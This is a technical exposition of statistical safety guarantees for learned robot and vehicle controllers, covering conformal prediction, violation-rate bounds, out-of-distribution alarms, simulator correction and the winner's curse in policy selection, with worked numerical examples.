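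Changing the policy can also undo a calibration. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) used recordings of mostly small movements to calibrate the 90% prediction sets of a released model that predicts encoded features of a robot arm's next camera image. When they tested it on mostly large movements, the sets contained the true outcome only 55% of the time, although neither the model nor the arm had changed. Giving more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that had become more common restored coverage to about 91%, but the 500 weighted cases then carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. The test drew on the same 192 recorded transitions as the calibration, so it included no entirely new movements.

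### From state error to cost error

Even a correct distribution over states can lead to a wrong safety margin if the cost jumps at a threshold. Suppose a model predicts that a robot arm will pass 2 centimetres from an obstacle, and its epistemic standard deviation of 1 centimetre is correct. Contact has a cost of 100, a miss has a cost of 0, and the budget is 25. The probability of contact is 2.3%. With β = 2, the agent's bound depends on how it converts the gap into a cost.

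| What the agent uses | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full distribution of the gap | 2.3 | 14.9 | 32 |
| The average gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five members, none of which predicts contact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five members, one of which predicts contact | 20 | 45 | 109 |

The agent refuses when it uses the full distribution. But with five members drawn from that distribution, there is an 89% chance that none predicts contact. In that case, the members still disagree about the gap, but all predict zero cost, so the margin is zero for any β.

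Errors in the tails also have a large effect. In the audit, 16% of outcomes at 100 steps still lay more than two standard deviations from the prediction after rescaling. If such errors are equally common in both directions, an obstacle two standard deviations away would be hit about 8% of the time instead of 2.3%, raising the expected cost from 2.3 to 8, even though one-sigma coverage was close to correct.

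Zanger and colleagues derive a general bound that connects model error with cost. The expected cost of a new policy is at most the old policy's cost, plus the change predicted by the model, plus a penalty of

4 δ ε / (1 − γ).

γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less, and δ is the largest amount by which a single step can change the predicted total cost. The term ε combines the model's error with the difference between the two policies. If γ = 0.99 and, at each step, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability and the new policy moves at most 1%, the penalty is about 12δ. If a collision costs 100, δ is about 100 and the penalty is about 1,200, far above any useful budget. The paper calls the exact terms intractable and limits average errors instead, so its algorithm satisfies the constraints only approximately.

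Singh's robot is an example of how a model can predict states accurately but costs poorly. Simulators trained from scratch on the ten episodes predicted held-out recordings accurately. In simulation, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes in a separate physics model. The recordings contain no falls, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. Testing the predicted joint angles during normal walking did not reveal this problem.

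An agent can avoid a false margin of zero by applying the safety margin to the predicted state before it computes the cost. It widens the state into an interval and takes the highest cost anywhere inside. In the robot arm example with β = 3, the interval for the gap runs from −1 to 5 centimetres, which includes contact, so the agent refuses. Safety proofs that consider every plausible next state work the same way. This method needs good bounds only for the state.

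In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) use such intervals to avoid long predictions. They train a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero at the start. If h ≥ 0 in one state ensures h ≥ 0 in every possible next state, the robot can never reach an unsafe state. Their algorithm had no violations on simple simulated tasks where earlier methods had hundreds. But the argument assumes uniform coverage, and they do not claim a formal guarantee, partly because worst-case bounds for neural networks are hard to obtain.

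Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, still simulate whole runs but treat high model uncertainty as a failure, so the safety filter learns to avoid uncertain regions as well as falls. Their method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold on two simulated tasks. They note that safety carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate wherever it is treated as certain. A good uncertainty ranking helps find the uncertain regions, but engineers still have to choose the threshold, and a spread that is 6.6 times too small at one step would let the filter accept regions it should avoid.

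## What can be checked before deployment

Once a policy has stopped learning, engineers can test it without relying on uncertainty estimates. They run it many times, count the runs that violate a constraint, and calculate how high the true violation rate could still be. The calculation is exact, but showing that the rate is low takes a very large number of runs, and the result applies only under the test conditions. The result also describes the policy as a whole, so the safety predictions and alarms that guide single actions need separate tests.

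### Counting violations

If a policy violates a constraint in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value u at which this chance falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Observing 300 runs without a violation supports a limit of 1% on the violation rate, and about 30,000 such runs support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If a run takes ten minutes, the first test lasts 50 hours and the second about seven months. A policy whose true rate equals the limit would cause about three violations on average during either test, so the engineers need to test where a violation does little damage.

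When k of the n runs end in a violation, the limit is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of only δ:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of n. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out that the same formula gives the chance of passing a test before anyone runs it. For example, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% ought to pass a test for 1%. With 300 runs it passes only if it has no violations, which happens 22% of the time. With 1,000 runs it may have up to 4 violations and passes 44% of the time, and with 3,000 runs it may have up to 20 and passes 92% of the time.

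*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing policies from outside vendors. To show with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time, engineers need 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 2,275 with 100. The paper suggests adding runs only while the policy still has a realistic chance of passing. This saves effort, but it weakens the guarantee if the engineers check the result after each batch. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing at 45 runs, but an 18% chance of passing at least one of the checks at 45, 77 and 105 runs. The engineers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by dividing the permitted 10% chance of a false pass among the checks.

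Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use the binomial limit in a different form in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. Their simulated car uses a simple controller to overtake other vehicles and switches to a learned backup when a calibrated safety estimate gets too low. They then run the finished controller N times from random starting states and count the k runs in which the car collides or leaves the road. By their theorem, the probability of a safe run follows the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1), with mean (N − k)/(N + 1).

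Taken literally, the theorem is wrong, because the safety probability of a fixed controller is a single number, not a distribution. In the proof, the error rate is also chosen after the violations are counted, although the result used there requires a rate fixed in advance. But the 5% point of this Beta distribution is exactly 1 minus the binomial upper limit on the violation probability, so the certificate is sound when engineers read it as a confidence limit. In 50 trials, the simple controller alone violated the constraint 46% of the time, compared with 4% for the version with five learned backups. Two violations in 50 trials give an upper limit of 12%, so the trials show a clear improvement but leave the remaining risk uncertain.

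### Independent runs and known limits on cost

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent runs, not time steps. A run of 1,000 steps on a wet road is one sample of how the policy performs on that road. Runs can also depend on each other. Suppose a team drives 300 clean runs over ten days, and the main danger is ice. If all runs on the same day share the same weather, the team has only ten independent weather samples, and the upper limit on the share of dangerous days is 26%, not the 1% that 300 independent samples would give. GS and colleagues avoid this in simulation by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every run.

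The expected total cost is harder to bound than the violation rate. One method is Hoeffding's inequality, which GS and colleagues also use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ average observed cost + (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where a and b are the lowest and highest costs a run can have. If costs lie between 0 and 100 and the average is 18, it takes 306 runs to show with 95% confidence that the expected cost is at most 25. If a run can cost up to 1,000, it takes about 30,600. Without a known maximum, no number of runs is enough. A crash that costs 1,000,000 and happens once in 100,000 runs adds 10 to the expected cost, and a test of 300 runs would almost always miss it.

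Every upper limit on the failure rate also depends on the test conditions. In one of GS and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot fails if it doesn't reach a goal or if its cost exceeds 100. The best policy failed in 2.9% of 10,000 runs, with an upper limit of 3.3%, so it passed the test for a failure rate below 5%. When GS and colleagues added random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, the policy failed in 39% of runs. Noise of up to 10% in the robot's actions made almost no difference.

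GS and colleagues tested nine combinations of noise and divided the permitted error among them, so that all nine limits on the failure rate hold at once with 90% confidence. Each combination would need 88 runs without a failure, instead of 45, to show a failure rate of at most 5%. They present the combinations that pass as a region in which the policy is safe to operate, but their evidence covers only the tested points. This policy's failure rate crosses the threshold somewhere between 0% and 5% sensor noise, and the tests do not show where.

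### Conformal prediction, step by step

To decide whether to attempt a particular bend, the agent needs an upper bound on the cost of that run. Conformal prediction turns the errors of any cost model into such a bound. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a fixed policy:

1. The engineers hold out n runs that the cost model did not train on, for example 19.
2. For each run, they compute a score, the observed cost minus the predicted cost.
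3. They sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate. For α = 0.1 this is rank 18.
4. For a new run, the upper bound is the predicted cost plus that score.

If the three highest of the 19 scores are 5, 6 and 9, the score at rank 18 is 6. A predicted cost of 18 then gives a bound of 24, which fits a budget of 25. For α = 0.05 the rank is 19 and the bound is 27, which is over budget, so the agent refuses. For α = 0.01 the formula gives rank 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the bound is infinite. A finite 99% bound requires at least 99 held-out runs, and a finite bound that fails once in 10,000 runs requires at least 9,999.

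The proof assumes only that the runs are exchangeable. If the new run is statistically like the 19 held-out runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the score at rank 18. This holds for any model, even a guess, and the errors need not be normal. If engineers divide each error by the model's standard deviation before sorting, as Pion and Vazquez do, the score at the chosen rank is a value of β fitted to data.

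The 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out runs as well as over new runs. Once the engineers have collected their 19 runs, the actual coverage may be higher or lower than 90%. It is below 77% for about one in twenty sets of 19 runs, and below 88% for about one in twenty sets of 999. The bound also applies to the cost of a single run, including noise, rather than to the expected cost. If 5% of runs cost 500, those runs alone add 25 to the average, but all of them can exceed a 90% bound.

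A bound that has to hold throughout a run needs a score that describes the whole run. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the largest error at any sampled moment of a run as its score. With α = 0.05, the resulting bound holds at every sampled moment in at least 95% of runs. Calibrating on whole runs also avoids overstating the sample size, because steps within a run are not exchangeable.

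### What average coverage leaves out

Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is averaged over all inputs, so its bounds can miss every time on wet bends in the road if they hold often enough elsewhere. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each input without assumptions about the data.

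A method that guaranteed 95% coverage at every speed, whatever the true relation between speed and cost, would have to give bounds that are infinite on average. Take a speed of exactly 17.3 metres per second, which almost certainly does not appear in the held-out runs. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the cost jumps to 1,000 in a tiny range around 17.3. If the range is narrow enough, the held-out runs almost never fall inside it, so the method almost always receives the same data in both worlds and gives the same bound. To be right in the second world, the bound at 17.3 has to reach 1,000 at least 95% of the time. The same argument works for any cost, however large.

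The argument fails for inputs that repeat exactly. If the only input is the type of road and there are three types, the engineers can calibrate separately on each. It also fails if they assume the cost changes smoothly with speed, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to meet it is to use a 99.5% interval for every case. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fell in one group of that size, the group's miss rate would be only 5%. If the errors are normally distributed, the 99.5% interval is 1.4 times as wide as the 95% one. Barber and colleagues prove that the crude method is essentially the best possible for arbitrary groups. For groups of 1% of cases, it needs 99.95% coverage and so at least 1,999 held-out runs. Narrower intervals are possible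 if the engineers name a limited family of groups in advance, as they must for calibration within groups.

*CLEAR* also notes that even perfect marginal coverage does not show that a method ranks its uncertainties correctly. The bound in the 19-run example adds 6 to every prediction, whether the car is on an empty straight or beside a wall.

The guarantee also lapses when the new runs differ from the held-out ones, as in the benchmarks on shifted data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, note that this happens easily when a robot keeps collecting data and refining its model. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the working miss rate after every step:

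next α = current α + λ × (target α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers α and so widens the next interval.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) bounds the fraction of steps in a run that fall outside the predicted interval. The bound is the target rate, plus a tolerance from calibration, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. With a target of 5%, λ = 0.05 and a run of 200 steps, the last term alone is 10%, so the theorem allows more than 15% of steps to fall outside. It doesn't guarantee that the interval holds at any particular step, so a collision could happen at one of the misses. The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

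### Alarms for unfamiliar states

Engineers can also have the agent stop or switch to a backup when it meets something unlike its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a safeguard for robots that work from camera images. An ensemble predicts the next internal state of the robot's world model, and any transition on which its members disagree by more than a threshold counts as a failure to avoid.

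They set the threshold with conformal prediction, using held-out runs from the same source as the training data. For each run, they find the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stay below. They sort these levels from lowest to highest and take the one at the conformal rank, which is the 96th for 100 runs and α = 0.05. At least 95% of new runs from the same source should have no more than 5% of their steps above the threshold. They first tried using the highest disagreement in each run, but one noisy step could raise the threshold so far that the alarm missed unfamiliar transitions.

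This procedure controls false alarms but not missed dangers, because it uses no examples of danger. Suppose the calibrated threshold is 1.0 and the robot meets a hazard absent from its training data. The ensemble's disagreement might be 3, which sets off the alarm, or 0.5, which does not. The threshold is the same in both cases because it is set using only familiar runs. The ensemble's members may well agree if they share an error, like the five networks that predicted the same wrong stopping distance.

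Seo and colleagues measured missed dangers in a simulated driving task whose safe region they could calculate exactly. The training data were 1,000 runs that never entered the failure zone. They calibrated several kinds of alarm on the same held-out runs and checked the safety filter built from each.

| Alarm based on | Threshold | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
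| Ensemble disagreement | Calibrated | 5% | 93% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.3 higher | 56% | 99% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.3 lower | 3% | 85% |
| Largest noise estimate of any member | Calibrated | 12% | 79% |
| How common the state and action are in training | Calibrated | 12% | 98% |
| How common the state alone is in training | Calibrated | 44% | 99% |

The same calibration procedure produced miss rates from 5% to 44%, depending on which quantity the alarm used. The engineers could not have told from the familiar runs whether their alarm had a low or high miss rate. They could fill in the third column only because they knew the true safe region, which nobody knows for a real robot.

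The alarm still helped in harder tasks. When a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, it failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the alarm. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with the alarm and 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty. They say their guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system. The world model can make wrong predictions even in familiar states. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so its disagreement may not match the world model's errors.

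*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates its alarms in a similar way, using only normal runs of a two-armed robot. It warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour all break the guarantee. Even the false-alarm rate is therefore guaranteed only while the robot and its operating conditions stay as they were during calibration.

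Engineers can limit how often a system misses a known kind of danger if they have examples of it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets a threshold for a robot handling a bottle so that the chance of accepting an action that spills is at most α, provided the runs are exchangeable. A 95% guarantee of this kind needs at least 19 examples of the danger. A laboratory can easily collect 19 spills, but 19 full-speed collisions are harder to collect, and it has no examples of a hazard that nobody has thought of.

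### Simulators and real trials

A simulator can easily produce 30,000 runs without injuring anyone, but those runs measure the violation rate only in the simulator. For the walking robot's policies, the binomial upper limit on the fall rate in the learned simulator was about 0.9%, yet the robot fell in every run in the separate physics model. Running more episodes in the learned simulator would have lowered the limit without making it more relevant to falls outside that simulator.

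A small number of real runs can correct a simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real run with a simulated run of the same situation and estimates the real average as

average of many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

The second term removes the simulator's bias. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) builds a confidence interval for a similar estimate by adding together separate intervals for each term. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the second term, which depends on the few real runs.

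Using paired real runs to correct a simulator's estimated success rate helps when successes and failures are both common. If a robot succeeds in 60% of 100 real runs, the standard error of that rate is 4.9 percentage points. If the simulator matches the real outcome in 90% of those runs, and its errors are split equally between false successes and false failures, the standard error of the correction is about 3.2 points.

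A simulator helps much less with rare violations than with common ones. The real violation rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of real violations that the simulator misses. If the simulator misses no violations in 300 paired real and simulated runs, the rate of missed violations could still be 1%, and a million extra simulated runs would not reduce it. Without further assumptions about the simulator, showing that the real violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs, which is as many real runs as engineers would need without a simulator.

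A simulator can show whether a run would have gone better if the agent had acted differently, because engineers can restore the same state and try both actions. They cannot do this with a real emergency. Suppose half of all emergency stops end in a collision under both the old braking policy and the new one. Real trials would give the same collision rate whether the new policy changed no outcomes or prevented a collision in half of the cases and caused one in the other half.

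*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method for deciding who should receive a medical or social intervention. It uses data from a randomised experiment to limit the probability, averaged over people, that a new person receives the treatment and does worse than they would have without it. No experiment can confirm that a treatment harmed a particular person, so the method has to allow for the worst case consistent with the data.

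### Which properties can be tested

The table sorts the main safety properties by what evidence can establish about them. "Testable" applies only to the conditions that the test runs came from and to a policy that the engineers fixed before the test. The next section covers policies that change in response to their own safety estimates.

| Property | Can engineers test it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
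| Violation rate of a fixed policy | Testable | Independent whole runs, about 3 divided by the target rate if none ends in a violation |
| Expected total cost of a fixed policy | Only under an assumption | Independent runs and a known maximum cost per run |
| Average coverage of a cost bound | Testable | Held-out runs of the same policy |
| Coverage within a group, such as steps beside obstacles | Testable | A group named in advance and enough held-out cases from it |
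| Coverage in each single state | Only under an assumption | A limit on how fast the cost can change between neighbouring states |
| True dynamics inside the model's bounds everywhere at once | Only under an assumption | A limit on slope or RKHS norm, justified by physics or design |
| Average size of the epistemic margin | Testable where situations repeat | Two independent outcomes in each of many situations |
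| False-alarm rate for familiar states | Testable | Held-out familiar runs |
| Missed-danger rate for a known danger | Testable | Labelled examples of that danger |
| Missed-danger rate for an unforeseen danger | Not testable | No examples exist before it happens |
| Real violation rate, from simulated runs alone | Only under an assumption | A reason to think the simulator includes every important cause of violations |
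| Real violation rate, from simulated and real runs together | Testable | Paired runs, nearly as many as a direct test needs when violations are rare |
| Violation rate after an untested change, such as worn tyres | Not testable in advance | New runs after the change |
| Whether an action did harm in one real case, compared with doing nothing | Not testable | None, though a randomised trial can limit the average rate |

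## How choosing a policy undermines its own safety estimate

Choosing a policy by comparing predicted costs makes those predictions less trustworthy. If the agent compares many policies, it tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimated. The new policy also tends to visit states that are rare in the data, where nobody has tested the model. Both problems can arise even if the model did well on held-out data.

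### Picking the lowest estimate

Suppose an agent considers 100 policies, each with a true expected cost of 27 against a budget of 25, so it should reject them all. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2, but the lowest of the hundred estimates is about 22. With a margin of two standard deviations, the agent accepts a policy only if its estimate is 21 or less. A single policy passes this test 0.13% of the time, but at least one of the hundred passes about 13% of the time.

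| Policies compared | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 23.9 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 22.0 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 74% |

An agent that picks the policy with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk was underestimated. Researchers call this the winner's curse. Estimates from a single model usually share some of their errors, so comparing 100 policies gives the agent fewer than 100 independent chances of a mistake.

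A larger β can compensate for selection. If every policy's true cost were just above the limit of 25, a given policy would pass with β = 2 about 2.3% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would pass 90% of the time. Raising β to 3.5 lowers the chance that any of the hundred passes to 2.3%, and a million policies would need a β of only about 5.5 for the same chance. A modest increase in β is therefore enough to guard against random errors, provided the standard deviation is right. Uniform coverage, which the safety proofs assume, already protects against selection because the bound holds for every policy at once.

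The same bias affects cost critics that learn from the minimum of several noisy estimates. With five equally costly actions and errors with a standard deviation of 2, the minimum is too low by about 2.3 on average. The estimate for each state depends on the estimate for the next, so over ten steps, with new errors at each, the shortfall could reach 23. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics of two standard algorithms with the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes, and found that the critics consistently underestimated the cost in the environments tested. The paper's remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and raises the predicted cost of similar states. This greatly reduced violations, but it can't correct the estimates for dangers unlike those the agent has already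 met.

### Errors that fresh data repeat

Engineers can re-estimate the chosen policy's cost from new data. In the example, the new estimate would average 27 and pass only 0.13% of the time. This works if they test once, but if they keep retraining and testing until a policy passes, selection bias returns. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 unsafe policies will pass.

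Training a second model on fresh data does not help if it makes the same mistake as the first. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the winner's curse can be arbitrarily large even when engineers choose a policy with one model and evaluate it with another trained on separate data. One cause is regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple by pulling its estimates towards zero where data are scarce.

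Shrinking a cost estimate toward zero is dangerous because it makes risky choices look safer. Suppose a lap through the wet bend costs 44, and each half of the data contains one such lap. If the penalty has the same effect as adding ten laps of zero cost, both models predict 44/11 = 4. The wet bend then looks like the lowest-cost route under the first model, and checking it against the second doesn't reveal the error because both estimates are too low by the same amount.

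Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from the past decade of the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies. All but two used a model's predictions to evaluate the policy. They then simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no policy could beat random assignment. Evaluating policies with a model's predictions still gave estimated employment gains of about 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies. The published gains may still be real, and one of the published teams has since established gains without relying on a model's predictions.

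A biased estimate does not always lead to a bad choice. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) simulated a system that generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Because the score is imperfect, too large an N is harmful. A method that chose N using a biased reward model did no harm while the bias was moderate. At the next level of bias tested, it chose the largest N allowed and did harm in all 300 repetitions. A method that reweighted observed outcomes did no harm at any level. Testing an estimator only at moderate bias may therefore not reveal the level of bias at which it fails.

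### How a new policy changes its own data

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formally defined feedback covariate shift. This shift occurs when an algorithm trains a model on some data and uses it to choose new inputs, such as proteins to make in a laboratory. The relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, but the distribution of the new inputs depends on the training data, so a different dataset would have produced a different shift.

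The right interval for a new input depends on how the algorithm chose that input. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) notes that conformal intervals adjusted for the resulting distribution shift depend on the design algorithm and widen as the designs move away from the training data. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the model and the data, so two agents that share both but use different search methods would get the same Bayesian margin for the same action, even if one searches much more aggressively for errors it can exploit.

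In an extreme case, the safety margin itself causes the accident. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example that works like a car driving beside a wall, with a model that has the steering backwards. The original policy steers gently, and the car always moves away from the wall. Engineers measure the model's error on these runs and set a margin of 1.34, which covers the error in 90% of them. A controller then uses the model and the margin to try to avoid the wall. It steers harder, in the direction the model wrongly predicts is safe, and the car hits the wall in every run. The model's error on these runs is at least 2.5, and a wider margin would only have made the controller steer harder.

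### Reweighting data from a safe policy

The agent does not know how the world will respond to a new policy, but it does know how the policy's action probabilities differ from those of the old one. Importance weighting uses this knowledge. If π₀ is the old policy and π the new one, the average violation rate of π equals the average over runs of π₀ of

violation (0 or 1) × π(action) / π₀(action).

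Suppose a safe policy takes the inside line through a bend 10% of the time and the outside line 90% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, there are 20 violations in the 100 inside runs and 9 in the 900 outside runs. A new policy would take each line half the time. To estimate its violation rate from the same runs, each inside run counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each outside run 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times, which gives (20 × 5 + 9 × 0.56)/1,000 ≈ 10.5%. This doesn't require driving the new policy or using a model to predict the outcome.

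The method requires the safe policy to have taken the inside line sometimes. If it took that line once in 1,000 runs, the data would contain no inside violation 82% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 0.5% instead of 10.5%. If it never took that line, the data would contain no information about it. Long runs make this worse because the weights of successive actions multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 actions in a run, that run counts almost 14,000 times. Adding a model's predictions reduces the noise in such estimates and does not bias them if the engineers know the action probabilities.

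Importance weighting on held-out data also avoids the winner's curse, as long as the optimizer never sees the held-out outcomes. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that follows this restriction and searches for policies that have a high expected improvement and are likely to show a statistically significant one.

### Conformal policy control

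If the agent reweights the same data for many candidates and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe, the winner's curse returns. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore calibrate the choice itself. Their method works as follows:

1. The engineers run a policy whose true violation rate they know to be within their tolerance, and record its actions and violations.
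2. They use part of the data to train a new policy by any method and keep the rest for calibration.
3. They limit how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. Each action gets a probability proportional to the smaller of π(action) and c × π₀(action), where c is a cap. A small c reproduces the safe policy and a large c the new one.
4. Starting from the smallest c, a program reweights the calibration runs to estimate the violation rate of the capped policy. It adds one imaginary run that ends in a violation and has the largest possible weight. It raises c until the estimate exceeds the tolerance and keeps the last value that passed.
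5. To act, the agent draws an action from the safe policy and accepts or rejects it at random, so that the accepted actions follow the capped policy. This is called rejection sampling. When c is large, it is more efficient to draw from the new policy.

The table applies the calibration step to the bend, with a tolerance of 5%.

| Cap c | Share of inside lines | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|
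| 0.56 (the safe policy) | 10% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 17% | 4.3% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 29% | 6.7% |
| 5 (the new policy) | 50% | 10.9% |

The program stops at c = 1.25. The agent then accepts every inside line the safe policy proposes and 44% of the outside lines, so a fifth of its accepted actions are inside lines.

Because the search stops at the first failure, the program cannot pick a larger cap whose estimate happens to be low. This alone does not guarantee the tolerance, so the theorem adds a term that depends on how much c would change if one calibration run were different. If c typically changed by 2%, a tolerance of 5% would become 6.9%. The exact weights also take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

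Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks where an unsafe action wastes an experiment. In three tasks where an algorithm chose which data to collect, the method kept violations at the target of 20%, and sometimes the resulting model was more accurate than without the limit. In another task, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols that had to satisfy hidden rules. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. When the limit allowed more than 60% of proposals to break the rules, the search did slightly better than with no limit because it wasted fewer trials.

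These tolerances are far looser than those of a safety system. As with ordinary conformal prediction, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration runs. None of the experiments involved a machine that acts over many steps.

The guarantee also assumes a stable environment, in which the mix of situations and the response to each action stay the same. Worn tyres would break this assumption, as would pedestrians learning that the car always gives way. Like other conformal guarantees, the guarantee holds only on average over situations. The method also needs a policy already known to be safe. Prinster and colleagues reply that any existing policy will do if its risk is acceptable. That is reasonable for a system already in use, but it doesn't help with the first version of a new machine.

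### Widening the margin after each update

Other methods allow for the effect of a policy change by enlarging the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car among pedestrians who react to it. The car keeps a certain distance from each pedestrian's predicted path. After each round of driving, conformal prediction gives the distance q that would have been enough for the current policy. The next distance r must satisfy

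r ≥ q + κ × |r − current distance|,

where κ limits how much the prediction errors can grow when the distance changes by one unit.

In a simulation with six drones, one drone started by keeping 8 metres from the predicted paths of the other five. Its first flights showed that 1.31 metres would have been enough. With κ = 0.6, the rule gave 3.82 metres for the next round, and after five updates the distance was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above the 90% target. If the true κ had been 0.9, the second distance should have been 4.48 metres. The first flights could not have revealed this, because they all used the same policy.

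In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds when the researchers recalibrated after every update without the allowance. With the allowance, coverage met the target throughout. In the 2026 paper's simulated maze with 17 obstacles, coverage was 66.8% after a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration but no allowance, and 99.8% with both. No version caused a collision in the maze or among the drones, so low coverage does not always lead to accidents.

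The constant κ is an assumption, like the slope limits discussed earlier. It combines how strongly the planner's actions depend on the distance with how strongly the surroundings respond to those actions. The second part requires a limit on how fast unknown dynamics, including other people's reactions, can change, and under the formula in the 2025 paper it grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if a difference in state can grow by 10% per step and each agent's influence on the next state is 0.1, the constant that links actions to outcomes is about 2.5 for 10 steps and 13,500 for 50.

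Such values are useless in practice, so both papers suggest estimating the constant from observed slopes. This has the same problems as estimating a slope limit, because some of the distances the engineers need to try may be unsafe, and a simulated pedestrian reacts only as its programmer expected.

### Monitoring after release

Once a policy is in use, engineers can compare its predictions with what happens. Prediction errors are more useful for this than accidents because they are much more common and most do no harm. In the robot arm test described earlier, 90% prediction sets covered only 55% of outcomes after the movements changed. In 20 independent runs, six or more misses (outcomes outside their predicted sets) would happen about 1% of the time if coverage were still 90%, and about 94% of the time if it had fallen to 55%. Engineers checking after 20 runs would usually notice the drop,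 but by then there would have been about nine misses.

Recalibration can also run continuously. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) uses this to set the safety margin while a robot learns. The method needs a safe dataset to start from, because the robot has no errors to learn from at first.

Under the adjustment rule from the previous section, with a target miss rate of 5% and a speed of 0.05, one miss lowers the working miss rate to 0.25%, which widens the interval. The working rate then rises by 0.25 percentage points with every success and is back at 5% after 19 steps. If a car misses on a wet bend and then drives 50 steps on dry road without a miss, the working rate reaches about 13%. The car therefore arrives at the next wet bend with a narrower interval than it had before the first.

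Such guarantees cover only the long-run average, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes of one online method. Periodic recalibration has a similar gap. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) recalibrates a critic at intervals during training and notes that coverage holds at the moment of calibration but not as the critic keeps changing.

Engineers can combine recalibration with reweighted data from earlier policies. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) does this and bounds the combined probability of failure. If online recalibration and the predictions from old data may each fail 5% of the time, the total failure rate is at most 9.75%. The agent can learn about some settings from the old data without trying them, but only if the reweighting is valid.

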